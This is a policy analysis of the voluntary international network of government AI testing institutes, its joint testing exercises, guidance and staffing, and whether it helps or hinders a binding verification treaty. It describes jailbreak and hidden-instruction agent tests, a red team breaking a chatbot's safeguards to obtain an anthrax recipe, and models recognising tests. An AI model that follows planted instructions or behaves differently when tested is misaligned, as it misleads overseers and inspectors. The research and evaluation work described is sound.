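# Whether voluntary government AI testing networks help or hinder later binding verification

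## Voluntary government testing and binding verification

Since late 2023, several governments have run their own tests on advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They check, for instance, whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Ten governments and government bodies collaborate on part of this work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). No state has to take part, and developers generally give access to their models by agreement.

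Some researchers want a treaty that would require states and AI developers to admit inspectors. Such a treaty could take over the Network's methods and staff. It could also lose support if governments that already test models together see less need for it.

### National institutes

A national institute is a government body whose own technical staff test AI models. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024, and Canada and South Korea then announced plans for theirs, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington research centre CSIS. Before these institutes existed, governments depended largely on what companies reported about their own products. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International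 Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argues that tests inside the companies were not enough for proper oversight and that states needed credible outside evaluations.

Most institutes can request a model but cannot require a developer to provide it. Whittaker, summarising a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists a lack of regulatory powers among the common features of the British, American and Japanese institutes. The EU AI Office, which serves as the European Union's institute, can use legal powers under the Artificial Intelligence Act. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) contrasts this with Britain.

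The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* advised against turning the UK AI Security Institute into a regulator, because that would risk its standing as a trusted and independent technical body. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, was more concerned about the testing institute's lack of powers. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group reported that the testing institute has first-rate technical staff but depends on companies' cooperation and has little connection to regulatory action. The group called for a dedicated regulator able to compel access to models. Both recommendations could be followed, since a regulator could order a developer to provide access to a model and leave the testing to the institute.

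### The Network and its change of name

The Network originated in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which leaders of ten states and the European Union declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The members met in San Francisco to launch it six months later, in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch...* (2024), a fact sheet from the American standards agency, names the United States as first chair and lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but take part only through the European Union. Kenya had not signed but joined later.

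The members adopted a mission statement under the name the Network bore until December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). In it they call themselves "technical organisations" and the Network a "forum". They name four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common practices for testing, which may include joint testing exercises
- shared approaches to interpreting test results
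- help for countries at all levels of development to take part

Each of the four begins with a plan and includes the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". No member commits to testing a particular model, sharing a particular result or accepting another member's finding.

The Network is therefore a technical forum without legal powers. Just before the launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) described it in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* as more a gathering of separate bodies than a body in itself, with no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They proposed a secretariat and a core of voting members. The members have since appointed a coordinator, but their public statements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 mention neither a secretariat nor votes.

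China is not a member of the Network, although it has some of the strongest AI developers outside the United States. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the founders left it out from the start. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's self-described counterpart to the national institutes. Because the United States and its allies were reluctant to admit China, Adan and colleagues had suggested that the Network accept individual Chinese scientists and university centres as associates or observers. In July 2026 the Network still had its original ten members.

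The network changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK government announced the present title and a "re-focus" on the science of measurement and evaluation, with Britain as coordinator. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). At the launch, the members had also worked on AI-generated fakes and agreed a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced systems. Their later work is about how to run sound tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes their first guidance document for outside evaluators, completed in July 2026. The guidance covers the choice of benchmarks, the comparability of results, record-keeping, and capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to find a model's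 best performance. Their next subject is agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

The refocus has mixed value for a future treaty. Inspectors would need agreed ways to measure a model, and the Network now works on little else. But measurements alone do not determine how much danger is acceptable. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, in February 2026 members left open, among other questions, whether evaluators should use "risk models" at all, meaning accounts of how what they measure could lead to harm. The American government also has its own purposes. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) links American participation to innovation, American values and resistance to authoritarian influence, and cites the mandate of the US institute, the Center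 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, later CAISSI), to help industry develop voluntary standards. The Network lost no powers, since it never had any, but its stated aims became narrower than those treaty advocates had in mind when they first wrote about it.

### What makes verification binding

To verify an agreement is to check whether the other side keeps it, usually by looking for violations, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains. Binding verification puts that check on a legal footing. It has four marks:

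1. The inspected state or developer has a legal duty to admit the check.
2. The inspector chooses what to examine.
3. The parties have agreed a rule against which the inspector judges the result.
4. A breach of the rule, or a refusal of the check, has a consequence.

The party with the most to hide can refuse inspectors unless it has a duty to admit them, and it can show them something harmless unless they are free to choose what they inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses both problems with challenge inspections, which its enforcement body can carry out when member states suspect a breach. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) takes these inspections as a model for AI.

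For AI, the agreed rule may be the hardest of the four to supply. Treaty proposals usually start from the amount of computation used to train a model, because more computation tends to produce more capable models. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would begin regulation anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Such a threshold only selects models for closer examination, which needs its own standard. Citing the researcher Luca Righetti, they note that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably cannot help an amateur build a weapon, but one that can answer them may still be no help. An inspector who wanted to halt a project would therefore need stronger evidence, such as a controlled trial with non-experts.

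Voluntary testing does not fully have any of the four features of binding verification. The developer decides whether to allow the test, supplies the model and can end the test, and the Network's members have not agreed on a level of danger at which anyone must act. National or European law can fill some of these gaps, as the powers of the EU AI Office show. A treaty would also give other states the right to check whether a government applies the rules to its own companies, which domestic law cannot do.

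Besides examining finished models, a treaty's inspectors would also have to find out whether anyone was secretly training a prohibited one. Scholefield and colleagues list ways to do this: reports on chip sales and cloud computing use, satellite and infrared images of data centres, energy records, customs data and site visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that the cheat is a well-resourced state and sets a demanding goal, for example making a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long. The Network's mission statement mentions neither chips nor data centres. At most, then, the Network prepares the part of a verification system that examines models that inspectors already know about.

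### The case that the Network helps

Scholefield and colleagues make the most direct case for building a treaty on the institutes. Under their proposal, the institutes would set a computation threshold and revise it as techniques improve. Developers above the threshold would have to submit to audits during training, at intervals the institutes approve, and give auditors a partial or full view of the model's inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that development paused. Inspectors could visit sites routinely and on suspicion. The treaty would need both the United States and China as members to be effective.

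This arrangement has all four marks of binding verification, and Scholefield and colleagues think parts of the groundwork exist. They point to joint tests by British and American institutes of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which in their view show that public bodies can audit such models and share what they learn across borders. They also argue that, for security reasons, an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. Other states would then have to rely on its findings, which they are unlikely to do unless they know and accept its methods. The Network would help because it produces common methods.

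Other writers reach a similar conclusion from the history of regulation. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford argues that legislators need evidence that a practice works voluntarily before they write it into law, because this shows that the rule will be workable and will not backfire. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft for a much stricter treaty, would also begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to full restrictions, as arms control agreements have tended to do. Rivals have worked on methods together before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union tried out seismic monitoring for a nuclear test-ban treaty in 1988 (*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, 2025).

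The two joint tests show that two friendly governments can examine the models of two willing companies, but not what happens when a company refuses or when the government receiving the results distrusts the one that ran the test. The proposal also barely explains how a forum that makes no decisions would gain authority over the most valuable projects of its members' companies. Scholefield and colleagues admit that a treaty may first require a change in how the public and policymakers see the risk. Better testing methods alone would not bring about that change, but the reporting of harmful incidents that they want from companies could help.

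### The case that the Network hinders

The opposite argument, that the Network makes a treaty less likely, has to be pieced together from the work of writers who did not reach that conclusion themselves. Some of them support compulsory testing.

Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, saw developers' cooperation with government testers as one of several attempts to avoid strict British and American rules. If that is right, voluntary testing can reduce support for compulsory measures, an effect called crowding out, because a minister under pressure to legislate can point to tests that already take place. However, Hersey was criticizing the conduct of companies, not cooperation between governments. Not all developers fit the description, either. TIME reported that at the Network's launch Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, unequivocally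 supported making tests of advanced AI systems mandatory, while urging governments to be careful about how they did it.

Relying on companies' consent may also affect what the institutes do. Adan and colleagues, who want the Network to succeed, warned that companies might be less willing to agree to tests if they knew the results would be shared more widely. An institute that fears losing access therefore has a reason to share less with its partners, even though sharing is the Network's purpose. Officials who had worked on these terms for years might bring them to a treaty negotiation, though that is conjecture.

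The Network may also come to look like a substitute for a treaty body. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) makes a thoughtful version of that argument. It responds to a September 2026 call by leaders of more than 30 countries for mandatory testing before release and for work on a new international institution. Komaitis considers mandatory testing essential but has doubts about the institution. His model is the Internet, which grew without a central authority, while separate organisations managed technical standards, addresses and names. After the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted much of the Internet in 1988, response teams multiplied in many countries and a forum connected them from 1990, without a world security agency taking charge. Komaitis would treat AI the same way, with capable institutes in many places, comparable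 methods and secure channels for sensitive findings.

The Internet analogy works well for sharing knowledge but less well for controlling rivals. A computer network that ignores the common standards cuts itself off from the others, so the standards largely enforce themselves. But a state that secretly breaks a limit on AI development may gain from it. Komaitis concedes that AI is far more concentrated than the Internet, and distributed institutes would make governments less dependent on companies for evidence. If every state passed its own testing law, the system could even have most of the features of binding verification within each country, but no government could use it to establish what another was concealing. A politician who wanted to avoid inspections could still cite the same argument to support relying on the Network alone, so a proposal for stronger oversight could end up delaying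 binding verification between states.

The last part of the case concerns the Network's membership. Allies that already share intelligence need a network to build trust less than the United States and China do. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (August 2026) reported that China has ambitions to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance. Two camps with separate testing methods would find it harder to write a joint treaty. But the divide has deeper causes than the Network's membership, and a Network without China could still develop methods that Chinese scientists later accept.

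### Help and hindrance compared with what

The Network helps if it makes a binding regime arrive earlier, makes it stronger or brings in more of the states that matter, and hinders if it does the opposite. A regime is stronger the more fully it has the four marks. For membership, the United States and China matter more than any number of states without advanced developers. A gain on one of these three measures can mean a loss on another. Ten like-minded governments might quickly agree a treaty on the Network's methods, but make the treaty less attractive to China by doing so. A slower negotiation might produce challenge inspections where a quick one would have produced only visits by invitation.

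In each case the comparison is with what would have happened without the Network, and governments would still have tested AI without it. The national institutes existed before the Network and had already begun to work in pairs. CSIS records an agreement between Britain and the United States in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, as well as British partnerships with Canada and France. Even the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose first findings were published in the week of the Network's launch, was the work of two institutes, so it is evidence for voluntary testing but hardly for the Network. The same caution applies to the sceptics' case, because companies could use voluntary tests as an argument against legislation even if the Network had never existed.

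Rivalry between countries and major crises also affect whether binding verification happens. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists appear to have reversed a push for regulation in the US Congress by arguing that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. Where that argument is decisive, rivalry has held back the law and the Network has made little difference either way. A disaster could have the opposite effect. The paper cites the international responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as signs that a grave enough threat can produce fast cooperation, even between enemies. The Network might not change when a treaty was signed after such a shock, but it would affect how soon inspectors could start work and whether they had methods that more than one government trusted.

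## What joint testing has produced and what inspectors could reuse

Members of the Network tested the same models together in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They were testing their methods, to learn whether several institutes could run the same test and get the same result. A treaty inspectorate would have more at stake in getting consistent results, because a government that disliked one institute's result could cite another's.

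### The first two exercises

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, a pilot in the weeks before the Network's launch. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), they tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on three public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), one of school mathematics problems, one of reading comprehension and one covering fourteen languages. Singapore's mathematics score was 89.9%, while Britain's and America's were about 95% and 96%. The three teams shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found that their software extracted the final answer in different ways and that they had set different limits on the length of answers. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

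The American team got a higher score on the reading test than the other teams because it tried harder to bring out the model's best performance. No team had made a mistake, so debugging could not close the gap. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, and the model scored 82.7%. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5% in Singapore and 73.3% in Britain. A treaty that limited what a model can do would have to state how hard inspectors must try to bring out its best performance.

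Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the members presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes its main part. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, privacy breaches or violations of intellectual property. Others tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions (jailbreaking). An AI grader marked each answer as acceptable or not, and speakers of the language then checked the marks and made the final decision. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest, at about 50% for at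 least one of the models in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, the model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the AI grader had accepted the answer because of the warning. Human judgement also had limits. Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts written to test for misuse no longer did so. Two states could therefore run the same test and disagree about what counts as a failure.

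Britain led a smaller part of the exercise, on hacking. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and on a benchmark of 13,000 prompts that France had developed internally. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the members had learned from the pilot. They agreed on their prompts in advance and all used Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software, which shortened the review afterwards.

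### The third exercise, on agents

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the July 2025 exercise, the largest up to then. The exercise tested agents with tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking.

For Singapore's part, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file or web page that contained hidden hostile instructions. The rest were innocent but risky, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. An agent passed if it refused the malicious tasks and handled the innocent ones safely.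 Model A was a larger, closed model and Model B a smaller, open one. In six of the languages, human graders gave them these pass rates:

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |

Across all nine languages, Model A averaged about 46% and Model B about 23%. The French and Korean teams put Model A's English rate at about 60%, perhaps because they left out cases that nobody could classify, so even the English figure is somewhat uncertain.

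Agents did much worse than models did in conversation. They passed 60% to 70% of tasks in their best groups, compared with about 99% in the second exercise, and even those results were below the weakest category of the earlier tests. The comparison suggests that agents are harder to make safe, but it can't show by how much because the models, topics and numbers of tasks all differed.

These pass rates also mix safety with competence. An agent too clumsy to finish an innocent task may also fail to carry out a hidden hostile instruction, and that second failure counts as a pass. Both models did better in Farsi than in English on tasks from innocent users, including those with hidden instructions. The Canadian team, which saw many more failed tool calls in Farsi, concluded that the models were less able to follow the hostile instructions and no more cautious. It expected them to become less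 safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it. An inspector who took the pass rate as a measure of safety could clear a model that passed only because it was incompetent.

Two AI graders also assessed the agents. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports averages of about 23% and 28%. The AI graders were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders. Disagreement was far larger in some groups of tasks. On English leakage tasks with hidden instructions, the Japanese team found that one AI grader passed Model A 28% of the time, while human graders passed it 84% of the time. With errors this large, inspectors could not rely on AI graders alone to decide whether a developer has complied with a rule. Newer models may agree with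 people more often, but inspectors would have to repeat the comparison for each new grader.

In the hacking part, British, Australian and EU testers gave two open models 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and varied the settings. The choice of benchmark mattered most, while changing the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Faults in the test environment may have mattered more. On one of the two benchmarks, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One task misnamed a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Errors like these make a model look less capable than it is, so under a treaty they would favour the developer. The report also contradicts itself. In the detailed analysis, a setting that makes answers more random hurts Model E, but in the key findings it hurts Model F. A government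 would want an inspection report checked independently before acting on it.

Every member of the Network except the United States took part in the July 2025 tests. Seah and colleagues do not list it among the participants, though it had jointly led the pilot and contributed to the analysis for Paris, and the testers used the American institute's version of Cybench. The United States still hosted the Network's San Diego meeting in December 2025, and CAISI (2026) reports that the preliminary consensus reached there reflects many of its own efforts, including its draft guidance on benchmark tests. American experts have thus continued to shape the common methods, but they missed the July practice in applying them with the other members.

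### A follow-up by Singapore and South Korea

In June 2026 two members, the Singaporean and Korean institutes, published a follow-up to the third exercise, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). They gave three models twelve routine tasks. In one, the agent had to arrange a meeting with another company without revealing that its own side was thinking of suing. The institutes shared the tasks, the grading criteria and the AI grader, but each built its own testing software.

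On the six tasks Singapore designed, one model completed 58.3% of its runs correctly and safely in Singapore's version (35 of 60) and 35.0% in Korea's (21 of 60). The model was almost perfectly safe in both, so nearly all of the gap came from differences in correctness. In the other five comparisons, which covered the remaining models and the six Korean tasks, the two versions differed by less than five points. Yet even with similar totals on the Korean tasks, another model met 90% of the correctness criteria in Singapore's version and 74% in Korea's.

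The two versions differed in how the simulated user talked to the agent, how long a run could last, and whether some tools were live or imitations. The results show that institutes can share questions and a grader and still get different scores, but it is unclear which difference mattered because the institutes varied all of them at once.

### The guidance of 2026

The members had meanwhile begun to write down what they agreed on. UK AISI's summary of February 2026 lists eight points. Evaluators should state their objective, make their methods repeatable in principle, check the quality of results and include estimates of uncertainty. They should report each test separately and in terms that policymakers can understand. They should also decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its typical one, and take account of different languages and cultures. The members left open how much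 to publish about sensitive tests, how to set priorities when money is short and how to test a whole product as well as the model inside it. UK AISI reports that by July individual institutes had published papers on these questions. Canada's paper recommended openness about aims and methods but not about sensitive material, such as questions on biological weapons.

The guidance document of July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turns such principles into instructions for running existing tests that software can grade. It takes evaluators through the work in this order:

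1. Evaluators decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure, for instance the ability to answer graduate-level science questions.
2. They survey existing benchmarks and choose one that measures this. It should be neither too easy nor too hard and have enough questions, and the model should not have seen the answers in training.
3. They write a protocol that sets out the questions, prompts, settings and grading. The grading must be the same for every model, but the prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance.
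4. They carry out capability elicitation and record every change they make. They tune on one set of questions, typically 70% to 80% of the total, and report results only from a separate set that they have not looked at while tuning.
5. They begin with small trial runs. For the final run they keep complete logs, together with the model's version, its provider, the settings and the version of the test code.
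6. They look for faults throughout. This means reading transcripts, catching models that cheat (by finding the answers online, for example), noting signs that a model has recognised the test and checking whether the provider is running a degraded version of it.

The fourth step addresses the pilot's problem with the reading test. An institute may still work harder than its partners to raise a score, but they can see what it did and know that it did not tune the prompts on the scored questions.

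The guidance leaves out red-team testing, in which evaluators attack a model's safeguards, and propensity tests, which examine how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. It also excludes tests of agents, assessments that need subject experts and studies of whether a model makes people better at a task. It does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results. Later publications may cover these areas, but the current omissions include much of what treaty negotiators would argue about, such as whether safeguards hold under attack and when a score is high enough to be dangerous.

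### An illustration: two institutes and one limit

Suppose a treaty forbids the release of any model that succeeds on 50% or more of a certain type of hacking task, and two institutes test the same model on 100 such tasks each. If one measures 44% and the other 56%, the treaty would allow the release under the first result and forbid it under the second.

The standard error is how far chance typically moves a result. For each institute it is the square root of 0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 100, or about 5 points. For the difference between two independent results it is the square root of 5² + 5², or about 7 points, so the 12-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors. If both institutes were measuring the same underlying success rate, they would see a gap at least this large about one time in eleven. Chance could explain the disagreement, but differences in prompts or tools could also have widened it, as they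 did by more than 9 points in the pilot.

A common protocol would remove differences in method by having both institutes use the same prompts, tools, time limits and grading, and preferably the same tasks. Sharing tasks also makes the comparison more precise, because neither institute can have drawn an easier set. Suppose the two institutes got the same result on 80 of 100 shared tasks, and the model succeeded on 16 of the other 20 only at the second institute and on 4 only at the first. The gap would still be 12 percentage points, but its standard error would be only about 4 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The institutes could then compare their logs for those 20 tasks, as the pilot teams did.

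More tasks would reduce the role of chance. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so 400 tasks would halve it to 2.5 points and 2,500 would cut it to 1 point. A model with a true success rate of 53% is almost impossible to tell from one at 50% with 100 tasks, but fairly easy with 2,500. If the 12-point gap persisted when each institute used 1,000 tasks, it would be more than five standard errors, and the institutes would know that their methods differed. Repeating the same 100 tasks would help less, because it shows little about how the model would do on other tasks. In the third exercise, the uncertainty levelled off after about five attempts.

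By the same arithmetic, the observed 23-point gap between Singapore and South Korea is about 2.6 standard errors if each run counts as independent. That is more than chance would usually produce in a single comparison, but this was the largest of six gaps.

Even with better measurement, the negotiators would have to decide whether the limit applies to the best performance that inspectors can elicit or to performance in ordinary use. They would also have to decide whether inspectors must prove a breach or the developer must prove compliance. With the usual 95% margin of about 10 points either way, the first institute's result is compatible with anything from 34% to 54%, and the second's with 46% to 66%. Neither result would stop the release if inspectors had to prove a breach, but both would if the developer had to prove compliance.

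### What a treaty inspectorate could take over

Several products of this work would serve an inspectorate as they stand, because they do not depend on what the treaty limits:

- Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, two open-source programs that run tests in a common format
- the rules for keeping logs and for separating the questions used in tuning from those that count
- the practice, adopted in the third exercise, of having people grade answers without the AI grader's marks in front of them
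- statistical methods that estimate uncertainty and separate the effects of different settings
- the pilot's procedure for tracing a disagreement through code and transcripts

Inspectors could keep the task formats, translation rules and grading guides, but they would need secret questions and would have to replace them as models improved. Most of the existing questions came from public benchmarks, so developers could train their models on them, and the pilot teams already thought two of their three benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart. Inspectors should also be careful with findings about settings. In the third exercise, doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes, but Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models.

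Much of the guidance would also have to become stricter. It lets evaluators choose many of their own settings if they explain their choices. Under a treaty, each side would have reason to choose settings that favored it, so the parties would have to agree in advance on the settings or on a procedure for choosing them.

The guidance also assumes that developers are honest. To detect a degraded model, it advises evaluators to compare their results with scores published by the developer or others. This works well when the degradation is accidental, but it is much weaker in adversarial inspection, where a developer may want its model to look weak and could publish low scores too. The model may also behave differently under test. In the third exercise, some agents remarked that they were in a simulation, and the guidance warns that a model may detect a test without mentioning it. Inspectors would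 need tests that a model could not easily distinguish from ordinary use.

The largest gap is the lack of proof that the model tested is the model in use. A developer could submit a weaker version, or change the model after the inspectors had left. The exercises did not have to solve this problem, since the institutes chose the models and could download most of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats it as a separate part of verification, in which inspectors must establish that declared models and their outputs were produced as claimed and that the reported test results are genuine. One method is to repeat part of the recorded work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. But a model's answers can vary even at its most predictable setting, for instance because of how a provider groups requests, so inspectors would have to tolerate some mismatch without allowing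 enough to hide cheating. Other methods would use chips that record their own activity, or devices that monitor the data passing between chips. Many of these technologies do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested. The paper suggests that national institutes could help develop them by funding research and joining pilot projects.

Better testing methods would not give inspectors an agreed rule or a legal right of access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that even if inspectors could prove that a model scored below a limit, someone would still have to show that the limit reduced the danger.

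## Trained evaluators and trust between governments

A treaty inspectorate would need people who have tested many models and can tell a sound result from a misleading one. It would also need governments to trust their reports. The national institutes have been training evaluators since 2023, and the Network brings together evaluators from different countries.

### Staff, money and turnover

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the largest government AI testing institutes. In mid-2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) counted roughly 100 employees in total, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The two figures don't quite match, because the institute also employs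 policy, operations and strategy teams, which should make the total higher than the number of technical staff.

The United States has more of the leading developers than Britain but spends far less on testing them. Its centre in the Commerce Department, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, that sum would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Australia announced its institute in December 2025 with A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026).

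Governments struggle to keep trained evaluators. The British institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year. The New York Times found that many staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* adds that rigid promotion structures can frustrate those who stay.

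In the United States, the centre's leadership has been unstable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since also served as acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news website The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the centre. That would be a serious loss for such a small organisation.

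High turnover has some benefit for a future treaty because it increases the number of trained evaluators. Suppose an institute has 100 posts and people stay for two years on average. It must hire about 50 people a year, and after five years it has trained about 350, of whom 250 have left. An inspectorate could recruit from those who left. But many of them would probably be working for AI companies, and a government under inspection would want to know about their past and future employers. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. A treaty body would need rules on such conflicts for all its inspectors.

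Secrecy further narrows the choice of evaluators. GovInsider reports that slow and restrictive security clearance can prevent experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. The British institute shares some of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so it must have ways to protect that research, but its public description does not mention secure premises. An international inspectorate would face a harder problem, because its staff would come from countries that keep secrets from each other.

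### What evaluators learn to do

With The New York Times present, four members of the British institute's red team tried to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in several ways, but the chatbot refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The team had also recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtained hacking tips in about six hours.

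Other staff measure how far a model can get through a long cyberattack, such as a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled person 20 hours. Others study whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, or how chatbots influence political opinions.

A handbook can teach only part of an evaluator's job. An evaluator has to judge whether another day of work would break a model's refusal, and whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because someone set up the task badly. People learn this mostly by testing many models, and few employers outside the AI companies can give them the chance. A government that began hiring only after it signed a treaty would need years to catch up.

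Staff at the institutes get less practice in finding out how a developer made a model. According to the New York Times, the British researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models. The British institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches", so it may see some of the process, but only what the companies choose to show. Inspectors who had to confirm that a training run stayed within a limit would need the full records and a way to tell whether anyone had altered them.

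Evaluators also get used to helping the companies they test. When the red team finds a weakness, it tells the company, which tries to fix it and reports back. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said companies strengthen their systems together with the institute. That is a sensible way to make products safer, but a treaty inspector would sometimes have to prove a breach that the developer denies. The inspector would need to preserve evidence, record who had handled it, and expect the developer's lawyers to challenge every step.

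### A staffing estimate

As a rough estimate, testing major AI models would require about 11 full-time evaluators. This assumes that ten developers each release four major models a year and that each test takes 12 person-weeks, such as three people working for four weeks. The tests would then take 10 × 4 × 12 = 480 person-weeks a year. If each evaluator has 44 working weeks a year after holidays and training, that comes to 480 ÷ 44, or about 11 evaluators.

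Assume that the treaty also puts five inspectors at each of 20 large data centres, or 100 people in total, to check that nobody is secretly training a prohibited model. Five people per site are just enough to keep one inspector on duty day and night, because a year has 8,760 hours and someone who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks covers 1,760 of them.

| Assumptions | Evaluators of models | Inspectors at data centres |
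|---|---|---|
| As above | 11 | 100 |
| Eight releases a year per developer | 22 | 100 |
| 36 person-weeks per test | 33 | 100 |
| Eight releases and 36 person-weeks | 65 | 100 |
| Two inspectors on duty at each site | 11 | 200 |
| Two rival governments each send a full team | 22 | 200 |

The workload would sometimes exceed these averages. If five developers released models in the same month, testing would take 60 person-weeks within about four weeks, which would require 15 people. The British institute alone still has more technical staff than any of these estimates requires for testing, although it needs many of them for research.

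Data-centre inspectors would have to count chips, check seals, compare electricity use with the work the operator had declared, and notice any machine hall missing from the plans. This is closer to the work of nuclear inspectors than to red-teaming, and the institutes do not train people for it. At $250,000 each, 100 site inspectors would cost $25 million a year. That is two and a half times the American centre's budget but little for a treaty between major powers, so the shortage would be more of trained people than of money.

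Some governments have verification experience in other fields. The Lowy Institute points to the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, which handles the country's nuclear and chemical obligations and researches new verification techniques with universities. Australia's AI institute has no explicit mandate for verification and no link to that office. The Lowy Institute wants the two bodies to design a joint research programme and the government to support voluntary trials of monitoring equipment in working data centres.

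Such equipment could greatly change the estimate. Early research suggests that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing. If instruments could do this reliably, inspectors might visit each site a few times a year instead of being stationed there. On the other hand, 20 sites may be too few. Australia alone has 160 data centres. Most are probably irrelevant to advanced AI, but someone would have to establish which ones matter.

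### The plan for exchanges between Britain and Canada

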